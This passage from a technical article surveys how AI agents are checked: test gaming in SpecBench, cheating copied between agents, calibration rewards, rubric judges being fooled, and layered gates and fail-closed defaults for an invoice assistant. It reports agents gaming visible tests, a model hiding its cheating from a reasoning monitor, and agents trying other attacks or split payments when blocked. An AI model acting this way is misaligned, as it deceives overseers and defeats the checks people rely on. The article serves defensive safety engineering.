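Agents can also exploit tests while they work, without further training. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can run tests that check each feature separately, but hidden tests check the features in combination. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked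 up the answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as gaming, which is probably too harsh. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of similar behaviour, points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming. Features that work separately may fail together because of an ordinary bug. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits mistakes at least as well as gaming.

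### Rejected cheats can still spread

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from learning it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or pass the test using a method the instructions forbade.

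In the main team experiment, the agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) then cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents who see a cheat accepted learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the working code. A warning from an honest agent was more useful, cutting the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 in one experiment. Behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

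The models' weights were fixed, so this was copying within a task, not training. When a new agent started a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared. But developers often train new models on the recorded work of older ones, which can make the copying permanent. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of such records contained cheating. After training on them, two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four cheated little or not at all. Removing the cheats from the records before training prevented this. Given Vaid's results, a company that reuses its agents' logs should probably delete rejected cheats rather than only label them.

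### Rewarding accurate confidence

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the model is like a student taking an exam where a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on correctness alone raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to above 98%, even when its answers were wrong.

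Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the reward. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence *c*, it earns

*Y* − (*c* − *Y*)².

Suppose the invoice assistant can't read a blurred account number and makes a guess that is right 30% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
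|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40 |
| 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 | 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × (−0.09) = 0.09 |

A right-or-wrong reward would average 0.30 in both rows, so claiming certainty would not lower the assistant's reward. With the Brier term, the average reward is 0.49 higher for the honest statement.

For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

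*p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence *c* equals *p*, its chance of being right, and the score is then *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another common choice, lacks this second property. It would give an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right an average of about −0.31, while a wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, so the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

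Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short texts, then tested it on similar questions and six other datasets. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
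| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to state confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly removed the miscalibration on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets it halved the calibration error, but the remaining gap of 0.21 could still mislead someone who relies on the stated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods helped but lowered accuracy in its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the Brier reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, and recommends measuring calibration separately on new data.

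Calculating the reward also requires knowing which answers were right. If the verifier accepts some forged invoices as genuine, the assistant will learn to predict the verifier's verdict, and its confidence will be too high by the rate of these errors.

### Rubrics for tasks without a program check

For open-ended tasks, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of quality criteria that a judge scores one at a time. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. For an email that discloses a conflict of interest, the criteria might be that it names the conflict (weight 0.5), explains its effect on the supplier (0.3) and uses plain language (0.2). If the judge gives these 100, 40 and 80 points, the reward is 50 + 12 + 16 = 78. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, which a program can check.

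As with the eight invoice totals, a model learns nothing from a rubric if all its answers score alike. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a second model, the tutor, to make such tasks harder. The tutor compares two of the learner's answers. If it can't tell which is better, it keeps all the original requirements, adds a new one to the task, such as a word limit, and adds matching criteria to the rubric.

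The learner had 1.7 billion parameters, and the tutor, which also served as judge, had 8 billion. GPT-5-mini graded the results on three benchmarks of complex instructions.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.12 |
| Fixed tasks and rubrics | 50.51 |
| Fixed tasks, rubrics that adapt to the learner | 51.04 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 51.96 |

The tutor produced twice the gain of fixed rubrics, but both gains were small. The benchmarks test whether a model can follow many requirements at once, which is the skill the tutor trains, so the method may help less with other kinds of quality. The method also makes the judge's scores more varied without making them more accurate.

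The accuracy of a check matters a great deal when it is used to train a model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then checked the results with a panel of three frontier models that had no part in the training. With the weak judge, the share of criteria that the judge marked as newly met but the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

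A strong judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including specific content, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. An assistant trained on the disclosure rubric above could similarly learn to bury the conflict in a long email that meets every criterion.

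Some tasks allow rewards from both program checks and rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports a study in which using program checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Mahmoud and colleagues could detect these problems only because they had not used the panel in training. The training reward kept rising under the weak judge, but the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and then fell.

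*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this kind of outside information is necessary. As with the log that marks every invoice "95% sure", the training record would be the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, so no monitor that sees only the record can distinguish the two cases, even with more data from the same verifier.

A model trained against an incomplete check can learn to pass it without answering correctly. Researchers demonstrated this with a small model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training,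 which raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%. Auditing every accepted answer raised it to 97.2%.

This experiment and the renaming check in Helff and colleagues' puzzles also show what a developer gives up by keeping a good check out of training. The renaming check prevented the gaming when it was used as the reward. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct verifier on every tenth training step was enough to prevent most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

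However, if a check is part of the reward, the model may learn to get around it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues with a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they added the monitor to the reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating.

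A check can become less reliable even if it is never part of the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that information leaks when developers repeatedly use test results to choose between versions or decide when to stop. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of the invoice assistant on the same 100 invoices, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 95% by luck. The company would need to test that version on new invoices to find out that it is no better than the others.

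Testing the assistant on new invoices can show whether it has memorised old cases. But if the same judge scores them, the test can't show whether the assistant has learned to use a phrase that the judge always scores highly. An independent judge can reveal this unless it has the same weakness. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models trained with stronger judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to catch them.

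Training a model to pass a sound check, such as a proof checker without bugs, doesn't weaken what a pass guarantees. A developer can therefore use the check in the reward and still rely on it, as long as someone other than the model writes the specification. Tests and judges provide only evidence, and that evidence is weaker once the model has been trained to satisfy them.

When a check depends on expert labels, the developer can divide them between training and testing. If a lawyer reviews 400 of the assistant's disclosures, the developer could train on 300 of the verdicts and keep 100 for a final test. This leaves a quarter of the expensive labels out of training, and the test will still be imprecise. If the lawyer finds 80 of the 100 disclosures adequate, the standard error is 4 percentage points. If the developer later trains on those 100 as well, it will have to pay the lawyer for new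 verdicts to test on.

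## Designing a system around constraints that are checked differently

Developers can most easily decide how to check each constraint while they are still choosing the agent's tools and what to log. A gate can't check for a manager's approval that no system recorded, and an auditor can't measure calibration if the assistant never stated its confidence.

Adding checks without such a plan leaves gaps. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. For each place, an AI agent that couldn't see the code listed what the surrounding program ought to ensure, and a second agent compared this list with the actual checks. The program made checks both before and after the call in 82% of places, but 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of places met all of theirs. People reviewed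 every step, though what a program ought to ensure is partly a matter of opinion. The team also tried to trigger 60 weaknesses behind the more dangerous gaps and succeeded with 38, all of which were stopped by enforcing the missing constraint in code.

The paper sorts constraints by how firmly the program enforces them. To stop the invoice assistant from emailing strangers, a developer could tell it not to (*prompt-only*), have a program check each address (*code-checked*), or give it an email tool that can reach only the suppliers on file (*capability-bound*). A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model makes a mistake or obeys planted instructions, while a code-checked one fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint is the firmest, but it is much easier to adopt before the system depends on a general email tool.

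### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. It looks for hazards that arise when parts interact, even if each part works properly. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt it to agents in five steps:

1. List the people the system affects.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
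3. Work out which behaviour could cause each loss.
4. Choose the losses worth preventing and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn the requirements into specifications that a machine can check.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob the reason. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless alone, but here the combination discloses private medical information. The user values privacy, so the team requires that emails leave out private reasons unless the user authorises them. The specification is stricter and easier to check. It treats event details as private to the people attending and forbids any email from containing data that is private from its recipient.

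Each specification then goes into one or more of four tiers.

| Tier | What the system does | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | A payment after revocation |
| Must | Requires a further action | A confirmation to the supplier after each payment |
| Allow | Lets the action through without asking | A reply that uses an approved template |
| Confirm | Asks a person first | A payment above $5,000 |

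The second tier contains duties, which a gate alone can't guarantee.

Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for analysing designs. Alloy's analyser quickly found ways the agent could leak private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added, and useful runs were still possible. The analyser searches only runs up to a fixed length, and the team has not yet tested the rules on a working agent.

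The first four steps can be done before anyone chooses the tools. They can also reveal constraints that no policy document mentions. For example, a supplier values being paid on time, so late payment is a loss. A gate that blocks every payment because the approval log is down could cause that loss, so the company needs a rule for when its own checks fail. STPA can still miss a loss that nobody thinks of.

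### Facts that become available at different times

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single guardrail can certify an agent as safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms, check whether the residents have had enough to drink, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

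| Layer | Question | When the facts are available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Does the plan follow the instructions and the policy? | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Reject a plan to enter a room during a rest period |
| Operational | May the robot act in these conditions? | After it observes them, before it moves | Skip Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Is this movement physically safe? | While it moves | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

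Each layer has an *assume–guarantee contract*, under which it guarantees a stated result with some probability if a stated assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The first layer guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms. The second assumes this and guarantees that the robot acts only in conditions it is certified for. The third assumes those conditions and guarantees no collisions.

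The contracts let developers check each layer with a suitable method, such as using a judge for the plan and a mathematical controller for the movement. For the invoice assistant, the first layer could guarantee that a payment follows the policy, the second that the supplier's records are current and the invoice is unpaid, and the third that the bank pays exactly once.

### Adding up the guarantees

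Suppose the three guarantees hold in 99%, 98% and 97% of runs. They then fail in 1%, 2% and 3%. Even if no two failures ever fall in the same run, at most 6% of runs contain one, so all three guarantees hold in at least 94%. In general, the chance that all three hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

This bound doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. If they did, the system's reliability would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 94.1%. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, it would be 97%, which is the reliability of the weakest layer and the most the system can reach.

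Bensalem and colleagues use less optimistic figures for the robot: 95%, 90% and 92%. These guarantee only that all three constraints hold in at least 77% of runs. The actual rate may be higher if the first layer removes plans that the later layers would have handled badly. If the second guarantee holds in 94% of the runs where the first does, and the third in 96% of the runs where both do, all three hold in 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%, of runs. All of these percentages are illustrations, not measurements of a real robot.

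The paper also gives a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but this is a mistake. If all three layers fail in one run, the original bound subtracts that run three times and the correction adds it back three times, once for each pair, so the run counts as safe. In the paper's table, the "lower bound" is 0.830, which is higher than the exact value from the same figures, 0.826.

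Even the correct bound is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. To show with 95% confidence that the three guarantees hold in 99%, 98% and 97% of runs, a tester would need about 300, 150 and 100 independent runs without a failure, respectively. The confidence that all three conclusions are right would then be at least 85%. Bensalem and colleagues warn that an agent's steps depend on one another, that layers built on the same model may fail together, and that the company has to estimate the probabilities again whenever it replaces the model.

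### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues claim that three is the minimum. They consider each way of merging two layers:

- If one check covers policy and the state of the world, it either comes too early to know the state of the world or too late to stop an unauthorised plan from starting.
- If one check covers the state of the world and the movement, permission to act keeps changing while the robot moves, so the controller has no fixed assumption to rely on.
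- If one check covers policy and movement, it has to do the two jobs at different times, so it is really two checks.

The first argument is the weakest. An agent can often observe the relevant facts before it acts, so a single check just before the action can use both those facts and the policy. The gate for the approval rule does this by looking up the current approval in the same step that applies the policy. The paper excludes this design by requiring the policy check to use only information from before any observation, but many policies depend on facts the agent has to look up, such as how much a supplier has already received today.

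The claim is also hard to refute, because the paper counts any single component that handles all three questions as three hidden layers. The paper argues more convincingly that no check can use a fact that doesn't exist yet. The number of stages this requires depends on the agent. For example, an assistant that only answers questions about invoices may not need a layer for physical movement.

The paper answers four objections. Bensalem and colleagues consider training the model to be safe a useful addition to separate certificates, but doubt that it can replace them. They agree that a guarantee should be yes or no rather than a probability where possible, but argue that this isn't possible for a whole system with a random model and unreliable sensors. They answer the objection that three checks take time by saying that their design is for agents whose planning takes longer than the checks.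 Finally, they concede that a system could meet every contract by blocking everything, and that their framework doesn't measure usefulness.

### Rules that use uncertain facts

Datalog rules normally treat each fact as true or false, but a classifier may report only that a file is 20% likely to contain private data. Rounding each probability to yes or no can hide a risk. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of two messages that are 45% and 25% likely to mention a sensitive client. With a 50% cutoff, a gate would treat both as harmless, although the chance that at least one mentions the client could be as high as 70%.

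The system keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk consistent with them. Suppose an agent redacts file A, adds the result to file B, and emails both to an outsider. File A is 90% likely to contain private data, file B is 20% likely to, and redaction fails 10% of the time.

1. Private data from A gets through only if A contains some and redaction fails. The chance of both is at most the smaller of 90% and 10%, which is 10%.
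2. The email leaks if private data comes from A or from B. The chance of this is at most 10% + 20% = 30%.

If the three facts were independent, the risk would be 27.2%, so a company that blocks emails at 30% would let this one through. Assuming independence can cause much larger errors. If an agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a 1% risk that both runs fail. But the tool will probably miss the same name both times, in which case the risk is still 10%.

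Finding the exact maximum takes too long on large problems, because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. The system instead tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the resulting bound may be too high but never too low. The table shows results for short sequences of commands with a risk limit of 50%. Praline, an earlier system, also does not assume independence.

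| Method | Violations blocked | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% |
| Assume independence | 70.2% | 100% |
| Round each fact to yes or no | 70.2% | 100% |

A "violation" here is a run whose exact worst-case risk is above the limit, whether or not it actually leaked. A bound that is never too low always catches every violation, so it is more informative that the new system blocked nothing unnecessarily. The team generated the probabilities at random and left out sequences too complex to solve exactly. The new system took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for Praline.

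The guarantee assumes that attackers can't change the failure rates, for example by writing a name in a way that the redaction tool always misses. The bound can also become useless in long runs. If an agent combines 20 files that are each 5% likely to contain private data, the worst-case risk is 100%.

### Certain and uncertain findings in a car

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a voice assistant for cars that treats certain and uncertain findings differently. One of its rules is that when the air conditioning goes on, the assistant must close every window more than 20% open.

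A language model translates the policy into rules once. Before each reply or action, a program works out what state the car would be in afterwards. If the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the program returns the two missing commands, which the assistant only needs to copy into its next draft.

Another 25 programs make similar checks, such as whether the assistant invented a destination code. Their certain findings always force a revision. Uncertain findings go to a second model, the critic, which can confirm or discard them but can't add new findings or overrule certain ones. If the critic judges badly, it can discard a real problem or confirm a false alarm among the uncertain findings.

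However, a forced revision is weaker than a block, because after a limited number of attempts the published procedure makes one last revision and releases it without checking it. In the invoice assistant, a payment that still breaks a rule at that point should be blocked.

The team entered the system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each.

| Measure | With the checks | Organisers' baseline |
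|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one success | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks with three successes | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Tokens per attempt | 362,000 | 82,000 |

Only one more task had three successes, which could easily be chance. The system did best on tasks that test whether the assistant makes things up, where a program can look up the answer. It did worst when a request was ambiguous. A program can verify that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it needed to ask. A 19-second wait is a serious drawback in a car, though it would matter much less for invoices.

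### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A company might test a gate by applying it to logs from an agent that ran without one. This shows which of the recorded actions the gate would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done instead.

Suppose two versions of the invoice assistant propose the same forbidden payment. Both stop if the payment goes through. If a gate blocks it, the first version still stops, but the second tries to split the payment. Without a gate, the two versions produce identical logs, so the company can't use those logs to determine which version it has. Ray proves this for a simple two-step model and shows that how much it takes to prevent all violations can differ between two such systems.

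Ray also ran a small agent on tasks in which attackers had planted instructions, with and without a judge that blocked suspicious calls. Over 949 runs, the stricter of two judges cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but blocked 78% of all calls. The agent's success rate on its tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. On the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a judge, the agent's success rate fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

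A second experiment compared 389 pairs of runs on the same task with the same attack.

| Judge | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 34 | 5 |
| More lenient | 29 | 22 |

Ray takes the last column as proof that blocking sometimes leads the agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the difference may be random. On these tasks, 45 attacks succeeded against the agent without a gate in the first experiment and 38 in the second. A better test would also compare pairs of runs without a gate, to see how often the result changes when no gate is involved.

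A company should test the whole system with the gate switched on and limit how often the agent can try again. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent gets an explanation and a fixed number of retries. After that, the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. A gate can also block fewer legitimate actions if it takes its own earlier blocks into account. Ray solved a small example exactly, with the risk of a violation limited to 5%. The best gate with this memory blocked an average of 0.55 legitimate actions per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold.

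### When a check can't give an answer

When a check crashes, times out or lacks information it needs, the system has to either block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). The better default depends on whether wrongly allowing an action or wrongly blocking it would do more harm, and on which is easier to undo. For example, a late payment usually costs the company less than a payment to a fraudster. Failing open also lets attackers bypass the check if they can crash it with a strange invoice.

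Designs differ in what happens when a check crashes or can't reach a decision. The checks in the car fail open, so one that crashes reports nothing. *LEANGUARD* (2026) fails closed whenever it can't fully determine what a call would do, as with general shell commands. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on rules for robots, also fails closed but warns that stopping can cause failures when timing is critical. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) handles this by blocking ordinary actions while keeping a few emergency actions available, such as stopping or calling for help.

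Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. A company may not expect its default setting, which lets calls go ahead with an alert when the service can't answer, even for agents under enforced rules. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) advises setting all such agents to block calls instead (fail closed). It also advises checking that each rule can take effect where the gate sits, because a list of permitted destinations does nothing if the gate never receives the destination.

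Oathpost saves a record of each decision before it answers, and does not answer if it can't save one. Each record contains a code calculated from the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain. But if the newest records disappear, the rest still looks intact. Shaw therefore compared the chain with a separate list of what each client had received. In 70 runs with crashes, full disks and other faults, no decision that reached a client was missing from the chain. When Shaw let the database confirm records before they were safely on disk, seven decisions disappeared in five runs, and every chain still passed its own check.

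Saving each record first took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, one customer could still get about 58 decisions a second, far more than an accounts department needs. However, the log shows decisions, not completed actions. It includes 287 requests that got no answer and another 4,548 decisions that arrived too late for the client to use.

### A design for the invoice assistant

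The table lists a check for each main constraint from earlier sections, and adds a rule against double payment of the kind an STPA analysis would produce. The default applies when the check can't determine whether the constraint is met.

| Constraint | Check | Stage | Source of facts | Default | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line items add up to the total | A program adds them up | Before the assistant proposes payment | Amounts that a model reads from the invoice | A clerk checks | False amounts that add up |
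| At most $10,000 per recipient per day | Gate | Before each payment | The gate's own totals and a trusted clock | Block | One supplier under two names |
| Nothing goes out after revocation | Gate | Before each payment or email | Access system | Block | A payment the bank has already accepted |
| Payments above $5,000 have prior approval | Gate | Before each payment | Approval log and staff directory | Block and ask a manager | Careless approvals and split invoices |
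| The company pays each invoice once | The bank rejects a repeated payment identifier | At the bank | Bank records | Hold until the bank confirms what happened | The same invoice under a new number |
| Disclosures are adequate | A program looks for the approved paragraph, and a judge reads the rest | Before each email | The email and the register of conflicts | A person reads it | The judge's misses and unrecorded conflicts |
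| The bank balance doesn't affect emails | The assistant has no access to the balance | When the company sets up the tools | Permission settings | No access | A rejected payment reveals a low balance |
| A reworded invoice gets the same decision | Tests on reworded and identical copies | Before release | Rewordings that a clerk has approved | Don't release | Wordings nobody tested |
| "95% sure" is right 95% of the time | Audit of a random sample | Every month | Suppliers' answers to phone calls | A person reviews every invoice | Forgeries the phone calls miss |
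| Every invoice gets an answer within 30 days | A timer alerts a clerk on day 25 | Every day | Mail server | A clerk goes through the inbox | An invoice that never arrived |

Some of these checks depend on others. The company can skip the human review of an invoice only if the assistant's stated confidence is accurate, so if an audit fails, people should go back to reviewing every invoice. The gate for the daily cap counts each payment when approving it, even if the bank later rejects the payment. This can delay a legitimate payment until the next day, but because the total never falls, the rule can be written in the limited language that a program can check for mistakes.

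If the system fails closed, the electricity bill could go unpaid while the approval log is down. As with the robot's emergency actions, the company can approve a short list of essential payments in advance, each with a fixed account and a maximum amount. The daily cap and the ban on payments after revocation would still apply.

When the company replaces the model, it can keep the gates for the cap, revocation and approval, because they don't rely on the model's judgement. It has to repeat the calibration audit and the tests on reworded invoices, and remeasure how accurately the new model reads amounts. If the new model also judges disclosures, the company needs new error rates for that too. It should also rerun the whole system with the gates on, since the new model may behave differently when a gate blocks a payment.
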